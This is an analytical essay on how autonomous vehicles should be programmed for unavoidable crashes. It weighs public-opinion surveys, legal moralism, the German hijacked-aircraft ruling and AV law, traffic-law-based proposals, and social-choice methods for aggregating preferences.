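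Participants in the study by Paulo and colleagues also favoured inaction when the numbers were equal. They chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, compared with 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. The researchers suggest that staying on course is attractive because it does not involve deliberately deciding to kill someone. Participants may also have found it strange for a car to choose its victim at random, or thought that a car which keeps its course is easier for other people to avoid.

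This seems to conflict with Bigman and Gray's first study, in which participants asked about action and inaction most often chose to treat them equally. But an AV must either swerve or not, so it cannot treat them equally in practice. Someone could reject inaction as a general policy and still choose it when the options are otherwise equal.

Training a system on people's ratings of its decisions, known as *human feedback*, may carry such preferences into software. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes an AV model with a utilitarian version, meant to produce the best overall outcome. In 200 test scenarios, this version never swerved left, although that was the correct action more often than any other. It tended to stay on course or swerve right. The researchers attribute this to omission bias in the ratings, but acknowledge that only one pair of people supplied them. Omission bias also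 cannot be the whole explanation, because swerving right is an action too.

There is less evidence on whether people judge machines and human drivers differently. In the fifth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, 376 participants considered scenarios in which either a human driver could sacrifice himself or an algorithm could sacrifice the car's occupant to save one or ten pedestrians. Participants rated the sacrifice as about equally moral in both cases, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support for such a law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Because the occupant's life was always at stake, the survey doesn't show whether people would object more if a machine swerved into a bystander than if a human driver did.

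### Small risks in ordinary traffic

All these dilemmas involve certain death, whereas AVs mostly distribute small risks. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied such risks in a survey in Germany. Participants used a 99-position slider to move an AV left or right as it drove between two other road users. The chance of a collision was very small, but it rose as the AV got closer to either one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, so a participant who only wanted to avoid accidents would have left the AV there.

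On average, participants moved the AV away from the vehicle with more people in it, and they moved it further when the difference was larger. When one vehicle carried one person, they moved the AV a little over two positions further for each additional person in the other. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. They also gave cyclists slightly more room than they gave a car with one passenger, even though a collision would be equally deadly for both.

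The pattern was similar when participants imagined themselves inside the AV, where moving away from the middle raised their own risk of death. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the conflict between morality and self-interest may be less severe when people face small risks rather than certain death. This is plausible, since accepting a slightly greater risk is much less demanding than accepting death, but their survey is weak evidence for it. They asked where the AV *should* drive, not which AV participants would buy or ride in. Bonnefon's participants also gave selfless answers when asked what the car should do, and became selfish only when asked about buying one.

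Krügel and Uhl recruited a representative sample of 4,104 people, but kept only the 1,807 who answered two questions about the task correctly. This was sensible, because answers from people who misunderstood the slider would mean little, but the remaining participants may no longer represent Germany. The results are also mostly averages, and an average near the middle could come from general agreement on a modest adjustment, or from many people who stayed in the middle and a few who moved far from it.

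### How much weight the answers can bear

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's users, who chose to visit the website, may not represent their countries. They argue that the site probably attracted people similar to those who would adopt AVs early, and that the results fit what is already known about cultures. For instance, people in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give answers closer to the American ones. Bigman and Gray unintentionally provided a better response to the concern about sampling. When they made people choose between two groups, their broadly representative samples gave answers that closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. At least for the United States and Britain, then, the self-selected sample seems to have distorted the findings less than the forced choice did.

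Robinson and colleagues object that clicking on a picture is too unlike being in a collision, and recommend virtual reality or driving simulators. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), a virtual driving study, agrees with the surveys that the number of lives at stake matters. But an AV's designers make their choices long before any crash, so a considered opinion about a policy may be a better guide to what people accept than a reaction under pressure. Making the questions realistic about uncertainty would be more useful than simulating the crash. The Moral Machine's users knew exactly who would die and whether each victim was a doctor or a child, which no AV could know.

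In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) makes a more fundamental criticism. Some engineers have used the Moral Machine's data as a benchmark, or standard test, of whether an algorithm behaves ethically, but LaCroix argues that such a test measures only how closely the algorithm matches human opinion. This matters because, as a scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* points out, some of the public's answers put dogs before criminals. LaCroix's point is a strong objection to treating a survey as proof of what is right, but surveys can still be used to test step 2, which is a claim about what people believe.

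The age of the surveys is a more serious problem. Participants answered them between 2015 and 2023. Even Paulo and his co-authors, who published in 2025, collected their answers in November 2023. Awad and his co-authors predicted that opinions might change once AVs had killed identifiable people. The surveys therefore can't show how people who now share their streets with robotaxis, and read about the injuries they cause, would answer the same questions.

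### Where people agree and where they do not

People in most places agree that an AV should put humans before animals and, other things being equal, save more lives rather than fewer. When researchers ask directly, large majorities in the United States and Britain also want AVs to ignore sex, fitness and social status. These are moral principles, and enough people accept them that step 2 is false as a general claim. People agree less about whether children should come before the elderly and whether someone who crosses illegally should lose some protection. They also resist laws that would make their own car sacrifice them, even when they think the sacrifice is right.

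Few people seem to hold that an AV must never swerve into one person to save many, so a strict rule against it would probably be unpopular. Yet when the numbers are equal, many prefer the car to stay on course. These answers are roughly what one would expect if people regarded killing as worse than letting die but thought that enough lives could outweigh the difference. The distinction between killing and letting die would then be a pro tanto reason, as Keeling thinks it is. The surveys do not establish that people reason this way, because a dislike of pointless swerving would produce the same answers. But they give Himmelreich no good reason to assume that the public rejects the distinction.

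## Whether law may rest on moral grounds

Even if most people share a moral principle, it does not follow that the state may make it law. Keeling addresses this issue in his reply to the Wrong Question Argument. He thinks it is an exaggeration to say that the public would reject any legal requirement based on a moral principle. He observes that the strongest arguments for punishing murder, theft and assault are partly moral, yet society broadly accepts the laws against them. Moral arguments might therefore help to justify a rule for AVs too.

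Keeling also claims, more generally, that most people accept a modest form of *legal moralism*, on which an act's moral wrongness gives a pro tanto reason to make it a crime. He cites no survey to support this, and a person can want the police to arrest thieves without having any theory of criminal law. But his comparison works without this claim, as long as some laws rest partly on moral grounds and people accept them anyway.

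### Modest and ambitious legal moralism

Keeling borrows the idea from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who distinguishes several kinds of legal moralism in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*. *Negative* legal moralists hold that the state may punish only wrongful acts, but that its reasons for punishing them are different, such as preventing harm. *Positive* legal moralists hold that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason to punish it. One of them, Michael Moore, applies this to every moral wrong, though he accepts that other considerations often count against making a law. Duff calls Moore's view ambitious. Duff's own view is modest because he thinks that only *public* wrongs, those within the part of life that people share as citizens, give the state a reason to punish.

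Suppose a man lies to a friend to get out of a dinner. On Moore's view, the state has some reason to punish him, but the cost and intrusion of policing friendships easily outweigh it. On Duff's view, the state has no reason to punish him, because the lie is none of the public's business.

Keeling's definition, which mentions moral wrongness in general, is therefore closer to Moore's view than to Duff's. This makes it less likely that most people accept the definition, since many supporters of the law against theft would deny that the state has even a weak reason to punish a private lie. But this hardly weakens his case about AVs, because they distribute danger among strangers on public roads, which is a public matter on any plausible account.

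The English judge Patrick Devlin gave the best-known defence of a stronger view. In 1957 an official committee recommended that Britain stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. Devlin replied that a shared morality holds a society together, so the society may use criminal law to protect that morality, even against private acts. He took the strong disapproval of ordinary people as a sign of what this morality required. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a society can change its morality without falling apart, and that the disgust of a majority does not justify punishing anyone.

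Duff's account suits Keeling better than Devlin's. Duff makes the case for a law depend on whether the act really is wrong, and Keeling thinks that a moral reason has weight whether or not society recognises it. Devlin's position would not help Keeling because it ties the case for a law to what a society believes. A strong enough popular prejudice could then support writing that prejudice into AV software.

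Duff also thinks that lawmakers should start with a problem in public life and consider how to address it, instead of searching for wrongs to punish. They have a reason to make some conduct a crime only if it is wrong and calls for a collective response, and they must then ask whether that response should emphasise its wrongness. A manufacturer's AVs might, for example, pass within half a metre of cyclists to save time. Exposing cyclists to this danger is plausibly wrong, and it calls for a collective response because no single cyclist could easily sue over a small increase in risk. But a regulator could perhaps solve the problem without a criminal trial, by withdrawing the manufacturer's licence. Duff lists licences, taxes, civil claims and safety regulations among the alternatives to criminal law, and AV rules are likely to take one of these forms.

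### How far the comparison holds

Duff argues that we cannot fully describe the harm in crimes such as murder and theft without mentioning the wrong. A burglar and a burst pipe may destroy property of the same value, but the burglar's victim has also been attacked. Courts also condemn the people they convict, and Duff argues that this condemnation is truthful only if the person did something wrong. So even a lawmaker who aims only to prevent harm needs a moral judgement about whom the state may punish. This is a reply to the objection that laws against murder and theft need no moral grounds because they prevent harm, and that if people accept them for that reason, their popularity does not show that people would accept a law based on moral arguments.

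Harm prevention is even less adequate as the sole basis for AV rules. Suppose two programs would lead to the same number of equally serious injuries, but one places most of them on cyclists and the other spreads them evenly. A lawmaker who cares only about the amount of harm has no reason to prefer either, so anyone who objects to the first program is appealing to fairness.

The objection still weakens Keeling's argument, because different people may support the law against murder on different grounds. The law's popularity shows that moral grounds do not *prevent* people from accepting a law, but it does not show that those grounds persuade them to accept it.

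Disagreement causes a more serious difficulty. Almost everyone condemns murder, but people disagree about whether a car should spare a child before an old man. Keeling could reply that the criminal law has had to deal with disputed moral questions too. Duff mentions two English examples. In the early 1990s, judges held for the first time that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, and Duff remarks on how little protest followed. This is weak evidence that people accept legal change on *disputed* moral grounds, since the lack of protest suggests that public opinion had already moved. The other example is more useful. English prosecutors published the factors they would consider when deciding whether to prosecute people who had helped others travel to Dignitas, a Swiss clinic that assists suicide. The state could keep a contested prohibition while applying it less strictly.

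An AV rule allows less of this flexibility. A prosecutor can show mercy after looking at what a particular person did, but an engineer has to decide in advance what the car will do. The comparison with criminal law therefore shows only that a rule is not unacceptable merely because its supporters have moral reasons for it, not that the public would accept a rule based on a disputed principle.

Forbidding a wrong also differs from requiring a company to build a value into a machine. A law against murder leaves people to run their own lives within its limits, whereas a design rule determines how a machine will treat its passenger and everyone around it. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, an expert group appointed by the transport minister to write ethical guidelines, raised a version of this concern. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*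 (2017), describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose whether to drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer chose instead, even correctly, someone else would have made a decision about the driver's life. The commission also thought a state that prescribed the correct choice might be acting paternalistically.

This is a good reason to be careful about rules that sacrifice passengers, but it applies poorly to rules that protect other people. Stopping someone from endangering a cyclist is hardly paternalistic. Without regulation, the manufacturer would make the choice, not the passenger.

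The speed limit is a better comparison than murder. Duff notes that driving above the limit is not always dangerous, but he thinks it is still wrong because it breaks a justified rule that serves public safety. Lawyers call such an offence a *malum prohibitum*, an act that is wrong because the law forbids it. He compares this to a case in which people carry knives only because others do. Carrying one for protection may be innocent until the community bans knives, but then people ought to leave them at home. AV manufacturers might be in a similar position. A company that protects its passengers a little more than cyclists because its competitors do the same may be doing nothing clearly wrong. If a legislature then sets a fair standard for all manufacturers, the company ought to follow it.

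A legislature can regulate AVs without first proving that the manufacturers did wrong, but it must show that the rule serves the common good and places no unreasonable burden on anyone. Both are moral claims, so moral reasoning still has a role in making the rule, though a different one from its role in the law of murder.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

German lawmakers have written several moral claims into rules for AVs, against the background of a constitutional case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down a plane that hijackers intended to use as a weapon. The legal scholar Oliver Lepsius described the question as whether the state may weigh the lives of people in the plane against those in the target area. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in its *Judgment of 15 February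 2006*. The judges found that the federal legislature had no power to pass it, and that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate the right to life and human dignity.

Their central argument was that the state would be treating the passengers and crew as mere objects, by killing them as a means of saving others. The judges considered several arguments in the law's defence:

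- *The passengers consent to the risk when they board.* The judges called this an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- *The passengers are doomed anyway.* The judges replied that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. They added that officials on the ground could rarely be sure that the people on board were beyond rescue.
- *The passengers have become part of the weapon.* In the judges' view, this denies that the passengers are human beings.
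- *Citizens must sacrifice themselves for the community if necessary.* The judges did not decide whether such a duty could exist when someone attacks the state's very existence, because the law dealt with lesser dangers.
- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* The judges agreed, but held that it may use only constitutional means to do so.

They reached a different conclusion about a plane carrying only the hijackers. Shooting it down would hold the hijackers responsible for a danger they had created and could end at any time, so it would not violate their dignity. The provision was void even for this case because the legislature had lacked the power to pass it.

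The ruling shows that a legal system can use a moral principle to limit what a majority may do. An elected parliament had weighed the lives at stake and passed the law, and the court rejected it because it violated human dignity. This partly supports Keeling, who thinks that public approval isn't enough to make a rule acceptable. Himmelreich could respond that the principle bound parliament because it was in the constitution, which Germans accept as the framework for settling disputes. The principle would then get its authority from a political procedure, although the judges still needed moral reasoning to decide what it required in the case of a hijacked plane.

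The idea of dignity also affects how German lawyers think about algorithms. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), observes that if the law allowed algorithms to make life-and-death decisions, people could think it approved of the idea that human lives have unequal worth. Whether they would be right surely depends on the algorithm. This reading fits one that compares the victims' ages much better than one that brakes as hard as possible in every emergency.

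### What the German ethics commission allowed

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, had been a judge on the constitutional court. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules, several of which deal with unavoidable harm.

Rule 7 requires AVs to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The members defended the underlying moral claim, that human life comes first, as part of society's scale of values. They admitted that the rule could fail in unusual cases, such as when hitting a road tanker causes an oil spill or damaging a power line blacks out a city. They adopted it anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce accidents in most cases.

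Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, which means sacrificing one person to save several. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. This looks like a contradiction, since such programming may reduce injuries by hitting one person instead of three.

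The members tried to resolve it by considering the situation before anyone knows who the victims will be. They compared AV software to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk everyone faces at the outset. In their view, a program that minimises the number of victims can respect human dignity if it reduces every road user's risk equally, because it is then initially in everyone's interests, including those of the people it later harms.

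This condition can fail even when a rule saves lives overall. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has ten emergencies a year, and in each one a car will kill three people if it stays on course and one if it swerves. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions, requiring the car to swerve cuts each resident's yearly risk of being killed in such an emergency from 30 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. But if the one person is always among the city's 10,000 cyclists and the three are always among the other residents, the same rule raises each cyclist's risk from zero to 1 in 1,000 and cuts everyone else's to zero. The rule saves 20 lives a year in both cases, but the cyclists can accept it as serving their own interests only in the first.

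Real traffic is likely to resemble the second version more than the first, because pedestrians, cyclists and drivers face different dangers. The argument from equal risk reduction therefore supports fewer programs than the comparison with vaccination suggests. A weaker condition, that the program should lower everyone's risk to some extent, would be easier to satisfy, but lawmakers would then have to decide how unequal the benefits may be.

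Rule 9 also states that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. An AV could not, for example, drive onto a pavement and kill a bystander to save its passengers. But the members rejected any general duty on passengers to give up their lives for others.

The members could not agree on whether a car should be required to choose the course in which the fewest people die when several are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many will survive. The requirement seemed reasonable to some extent, but they called for further study. This is an example of the disagreement Himmelreich has in mind, and it arose within a small group of experts after months of discussion. They still agreed on other moral rules.

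According to Traffic Technology Today, the cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the results. The Technical University of Munich publicised the rules on its page *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, in an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The headline makes more sense as a demand that programmers should not rank people by their worth. Programmers could not follow it literally, because even one who never considers life-and-death emergencies helps to determine what the car does in them.

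### From ethical rules to legislation

In March 2021 the German government sent parliament a bill on autonomous driving, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). It required AVs to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives by personal features. The act followed that July, as Kirchmair (2021) notes in *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?*.

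| Issue | Ethics commission, 2017 | Clause on unavoidable harm in the bill, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People against property | Accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury | Human life has the highest priority |
| Personal features of victims | No distinction by age, sex or constitution | No weighting by personal features |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | A general aim of reducing harm |
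| People with no part in the risk | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice them | No specific rule |

The clause left out the questions that had caused the commission the most trouble. Judging by the surveys of public opinion, the rest was mostly uncontroversial.

Age is the exception, because people's answers about favouring the young depended heavily on how researchers asked the question, yet the German rule forbids any such preference. The rule therefore requires manufacturers to follow a moral principle, the equal worth of persons, where public opinion is divided at best. None of these surveys measured how Germans would react to the rule, and people who favour the young on a website may still tolerate a law that requires equal treatment. Even so, the rule is a better precedent for Keeling than the laws against murder or theft, because lawmakers did not wait for the public to agree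 on the principle.

The bill also shows how a state can impose a value without using the criminal law. A manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its vehicle meets the technical requirements, including those on accident avoidance. The Federal Motor Transport Authority then issues an operating permit if the vehicle qualifies. A company that wants to favour the young isn't put on trial for that view, but it cannot get approval for a car that acts on it.

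But a permit system needs precise requirements, and the clause sets no numbers. A car could comply while giving cyclists very little room or a great deal. The government left the technical details to an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which lawmakers amended as recently as May 2026. Even where people agree on equal human worth, those who draft and apply such regulations must still decide how much risk a cyclist should bear so that traffic can keep moving.

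### Acts, omissions and necessity

Lawyers already distinguish between harming people and failing to protect them, as in the ruling on hijacked aircraft. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, and the judges gave it wide discretion in how to do so, but no discretion to kill the innocent people on board. Under this ruling, the state must sometimes let a larger number of people die rather than kill a smaller number.

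Outside such extreme cases, an omission is usually unlawful only if the person had a duty to act. In English law, a parent or lifeguard who walks past a drowning child may commit an offence, but a stranger generally does not. German law can punish even the stranger for failing to help.

An AV is rarely in the stranger's position. The people who put it on the road have duties to other road users, including a duty to make it stop for a pedestrian when it can. If the car fails to brake and hits her, the company cannot defend itself by saying that the car merely continued on its course. The legal distinction between acts and omissions therefore does not match the Moral Machine's contrast between swerving and staying on course. The law also cannot settle whether the difference between harming and failing to protect matters morally just by adopting that distinction.

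*Necessity* is the claim that someone had to break the law to prevent something worse. German criminal lawyers distinguish acts that are *justified*, and therefore lawful, from unlawful acts for which we should not blame the person. In Rule 8, the ethics commission applied this distinction to a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others. The driver acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Similarly, the constitutional court held in 2006 that parliament could not authorise shooting down a plane with innocent people on board, but did not decide how criminal courts should treat someone who ordered it anyway.

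The commission concluded that engineers cannot readily turn these judgements into software. A court looks back at one emergency and considers its particular circumstances, but a programmer has to write general instructions in advance. Another reason to agree is that courts may excuse a driver because she was terrified and had a second to decide, whereas a programmer who writes an instruction to kill one person and save three has had months to think about it. He cannot use the driver's excuse, so someone must show that the instruction is justified if it is to be lawful.

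However, a car maker is not liable for every death its system causes. The commission compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks. The members thought the same principle should apply to AVs. It protects a company whose car makes a rare mistake, but it would not obviously protect one that deliberately programmed the car to sacrifice a bystander.

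### Deriving a car's conduct from traffic law

Existing law may already contain answers that manufacturers can follow. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, developed a proposal based on this idea with colleagues at Ford. He explained it in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He thinks more than a century of driving has produced a social contract among road users, found in traffic laws, appeal court decisions and jury instructions. The core of this contract is a duty of care, which requires drivers to follow traffic law except when they have to break it to avoid a collision.

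If a bicycle suddenly enters an AV's lane and nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid the cyclist. This would violate the traffic code, but Gerdes argues that it would not break the law, because the manoeuvre would be necessary and endanger nobody else. If another car is coming, the AV must stay out of that car's lane. It should still do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, but it may not bring an uninvolved person into the conflict.

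The AV does not count the people on each side or estimate who would suffer the worst injuries. Gerdes thinks such calculations are ethically dubious and practically impossible, because nobody can know how other road users will react or what a particular impact will do. He also expects that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would face significant liability. Under his proposal, people who follow the rules of the road would have nothing to fear from AVs, and the car would still try to avoid hitting those who break the rules.

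Starting from traffic law has clear advantages over starting from a disputed moral theory as a way to win public acceptance. People already live with traffic law, and engineers can turn much of it into requirements such as a safe following distance and a prudent speed. A car that leaves enough room also avoids many emergencies, so it less often has to choose between victims.

But Gerdes still relies on moral arguments. When he asks why an AV should harm someone who is not part of the dilemma, he is appealing to fairness. He also has to decide what the social contract contains. Some people in the industry think AVs should drive as humans do, and therefore speed when everyone else is speeding. Gerdes replies that there is no legal basis for this. Yet if the contract is what drivers have come to accept from each other, common practice is also evidence of its terms. He therefore needs a reason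 why the written speed limit has more authority than what most drivers do.

His solution also works best when one person has clearly caused the conflict. He acknowledges that a collision may begin with a mechanical failure, a falling tree or a sinkhole. For example, a tree might fall in front of an AV that can avoid it only by endangering either a cyclist on the left or a pedestrian on the right, neither of whom broke the rules or created the danger. Under the duty not to involve anyone else, the car must brake and, if necessary, hit the tree. This may be reasonable if the passengers will probably survive. If they probably won't, someone has to decide whether saving them justifies a small risk to the cyclist.

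Even when one person is at fault, it is unclear how much that should count. The constitutional court held hijackers responsible for a deliberate attack that they could stop at any moment. A cyclist who swerves around a pothole has made a much smaller mistake, if any. An AV that accepted her almost certain death to avoid the slightest danger to an oncoming car would protect the innocent driver, but would treat her mistake as far worse than it was. A sensible duty of care would let the AV put the driver at some risk. Under existing law, the standard would probably be "reasonable" risk, which engineers would still have to translate into a distance and a speed.

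Existing law can also be unjust. In Himmelreich's example, damages depend on a victim's income, so a company might obey the law and still have an incentive to make its cars drive less carefully in poor areas. If AVs follow the law, their conduct rests on rules that people already recognise as binding, but lawmakers need moral arguments to decide which of those rules should apply to AVs.

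## Letting public preferences decide

Lawmakers could try to avoid these moral arguments by adopting whichever rule the public prefers, but they would then need a method for turning millions of opinions into one decision. Himmelreich wrote that AVs confront us with "a social choice", a phrase economists use for the problem of combining individual preferences into a collective decision.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the social choice problem its standard form. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, and a *social welfare function* turns these rankings into a single collective ranking. The problem is to find a function that meets certain reasonable-looking conditions. Keeling points out that this assumes a lot, because the individual rankings alone must determine the collective one. If the moral design problem were a social choice problem in Arrow's sense, a moral argument could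 affect the result only by changing how somebody ranks the options.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose a society must choose one of three policies for emergencies. Policy A minimises deaths, policy B never redirects danger onto someone who was safe, and policy C protects the car's passengers. The society consists of three groups of equal size.

| Group | Ranking | A possible reason |
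|---|---|---|
| Supporters of A | A, B, C | They want to save lives and expect C to cost the most |
| Supporters of B | B, C, A | They dislike redirecting danger, but find it more excusable when a company is protecting its own passengers |
| Supporters of C | C, A, B | They think as passengers, and expect A to save them more often than B |

The supporters of A and C form a majority that prefers A to B. The supporters of A and B form a majority that prefers B to C. The supporters of B and C form a majority that prefers C to A, although one would expect a society with the first two preferences to prefer A to C. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

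A legislature that compared two policies at a time would still end up with a winner, but whoever set the order of the votes could choose which policy won. If the legislature started with A against B, A would win and then lose to C, making C the final winner. If it started with B against C, the final winner would be A, and if it started with C against A, it would be B.

Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem covers any choice among three or more options by a finite group of at least two people. In its usual form, it states that no social welfare function meets all of these conditions:

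- *Unrestricted domain*: the function works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Collective rationality*: the result is a complete and consistent ranking, so a society that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.
- *The Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers A to B, the society ranks A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on where they place C.
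- *Non-dictatorship*: no individual's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting fails collective rationality. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, avoids cycles but violates independence. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five outcomes. Half of the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. If first place earns four points and last place none, each pair of opposed voters gives x six points and y five. If u and v are no longer possible, the voters rank only the other three, and y beats x by three points to two. A car that used this method might switch from hitting one person to hitting another because a van had blocked two paths the car would not have taken anyway.

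Voting can still be useful despite the theorem, because cycles arise only from particular patterns of disagreement. They cannot arise when the options lie on a scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Suppose three voters want AVs to wait for gaps of 4, 6 and 9 seconds respectively before turning left across traffic. In a majority vote, 6 seconds would beat any other gap. Many settings for everyday driving have this form, but the choice among policies A, B and C does not.

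### Averaging the voters

According to Noothigattu and his co-authors, the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is that nobody has a formal specification of the true ethical principles. They propose to use public opinion instead, and built a system that works in four steps:

1. *Data collection.* People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims were passengers, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them were men, female doctors or dogs.
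2. *Learning.* For each voter, an algorithm estimates how much weight she gives to every feature. It multiplies each feature of an outcome by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. It chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable, allowing for some randomness.
3. *Summarisation.* The researchers average the weights over all voters. They do this in advance, because a car could not consult more than a million models in a split second.
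4. *Aggregation.* In an emergency, the car uses the averaged weights to score the outcomes still open to it, and picks the best.

The last step applies only if the car has no technical way of avoiding the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

A simplified example with two voters shows how averaging can produce a compromise. Both count a passenger's death as 10 units of badness. The first counts the death of a pedestrian who crosses illegally as 7 units and the second counts it as 2, so the average is 4.5. If the car must kill either its passenger or two such pedestrians, it hits the pedestrians, as only the second voter prefers, because 9 is less than 10. If there are three pedestrians, it sacrifices the passenger, as only the first voter prefers, because 13.5 is more than 10.

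Scores cannot form a cycle, and blocking an unused path does not change which of the remaining outcomes has the best score. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the best-scoring outcome would win or tie under nearly all common voting rules, applied to the rankings that the averaged model generates. Engineers therefore do not have to choose between these rules.

The system escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses more information than rankings contain and assumes that everybody's preferences fit the same scoring formula. Averaging the weights treats their size as comparable between people. But a voter whose answers follow a consistent pattern gets larger weights than one whose answers vary, so she has more influence on the car's decisions. Some people might welcome this, but it departs from the principle of one person, one vote.

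The researchers tested the averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas with two outcomes each. It picked the same winner as a Borda count based on a sample of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time. This shows that averaging loses little of what the individual models contain, but those models may still describe the voters poorly, because each rests on only about 14 comparisons. The researchers acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that users may have been poorly informed, that features such as gender and profession are contentious, and that the dilemmas left out probabilities and degrees of harm.

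They expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out. Random mistakes may, but a prejudice that most voters share will remain after averaging. Designers could remove race from the list of features to keep racial prejudice out of the car. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that omitting race is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically grounded. The first objection seems right. The second is too strong, because there is an excellent moral argument for leaving race out, although the designers would then be relying on that argument and not on the vote.

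### What happens to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging preferences can let a minority win much less than its fair share of disputes. They imagine a population split into a majority and a minority, in which everyone within a group has the same preferences. They represent each group's weights as an arrow, with arrows pointing the same way for complete agreement and in opposite directions for complete disagreement. The car follows the average of the arrows, with each group counted according to its size.

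The minority's share of victories can then be worked out from the angles. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population, it wins the following share of the disputes between the groups, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly:

| Angle between the groups | How often the groups agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 67% of cases | 28% |
| 90 degrees | 50% of cases | 26% |
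| 120 degrees | 33% of cases | 21% |
| 150 degrees | 17% of cases | 13% |

The minority loses influence because opposed weights cancel out when they are averaged. If the two groups disagreed about everything, the average would produce the majority's preferred choice every time.

Dishonest reports make things worse. Feffer and his co-authors prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its preferences so that the average matches what it really wants. Whenever the groups settle on a pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes they never settle, because one of them can always gain by changing its report. This happens when the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.

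The model is much simpler than a real society, and the Moral Machine's users had little reason to lie, since nobody had promised to program cars with their answers. If a government made that promise, cycling groups and car manufacturers would have a strong motive to organise their supporters. The survey evidence also suggests that most demographic groups lean the same way on most features, which would keep the loss of influence small. Averaging works worst when people are deeply divided, which is when Himmelreich thinks a compromise is needed.

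Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first uses the median of each weight instead of the average. This removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and uses that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority wins, on average, in proportion to its size. But Feffer and colleagues report that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. If the government drew one person for the whole fleet, someone with unusual views could set the rule for every road in the country. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting methods do not resolve conflicts of value, and they recommend debate among the people affected.

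It is also doubtful that every minority should win disputes in proportion to its size. A minority that wants cars to spare the rich has no claim to win 5 per cent of its disputes just because it makes up 5 per cent of the population. But if cyclists make up 5 per cent and keep losing disputes over their own safety, something has gone wrong. The cases differ in what each minority wants, which a measure of proportional influence does not take into account.

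### Whether acceptance is enough

In his own reply to Himmelreich, which does not rely on the defects of voting methods, Keeling concedes that public acceptance may be necessary for a successful answer to the moral design problem but denies that it is sufficient. If engineers draft ten rules and the public would accept four of them, there could still be moral reasons to choose one of those four over the others. There could also be moral reasons to reject a collective judgement that favours immoral principles.

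He writes that the problem is essentially one of aggregating preferences only if acceptance is both necessary and sufficient. Even then it would not be, because if acceptance were sufficient, all four rules would be successful answers and people's preferences would still not have singled one out. A voting method can also select a rule that few people accept. In an election with many options, the one with the most first-place votes may be the one that most voters detest. Accepting a rule is different from ranking it first, so requiring acceptance does not commit a philosopher to Arrow's problem.

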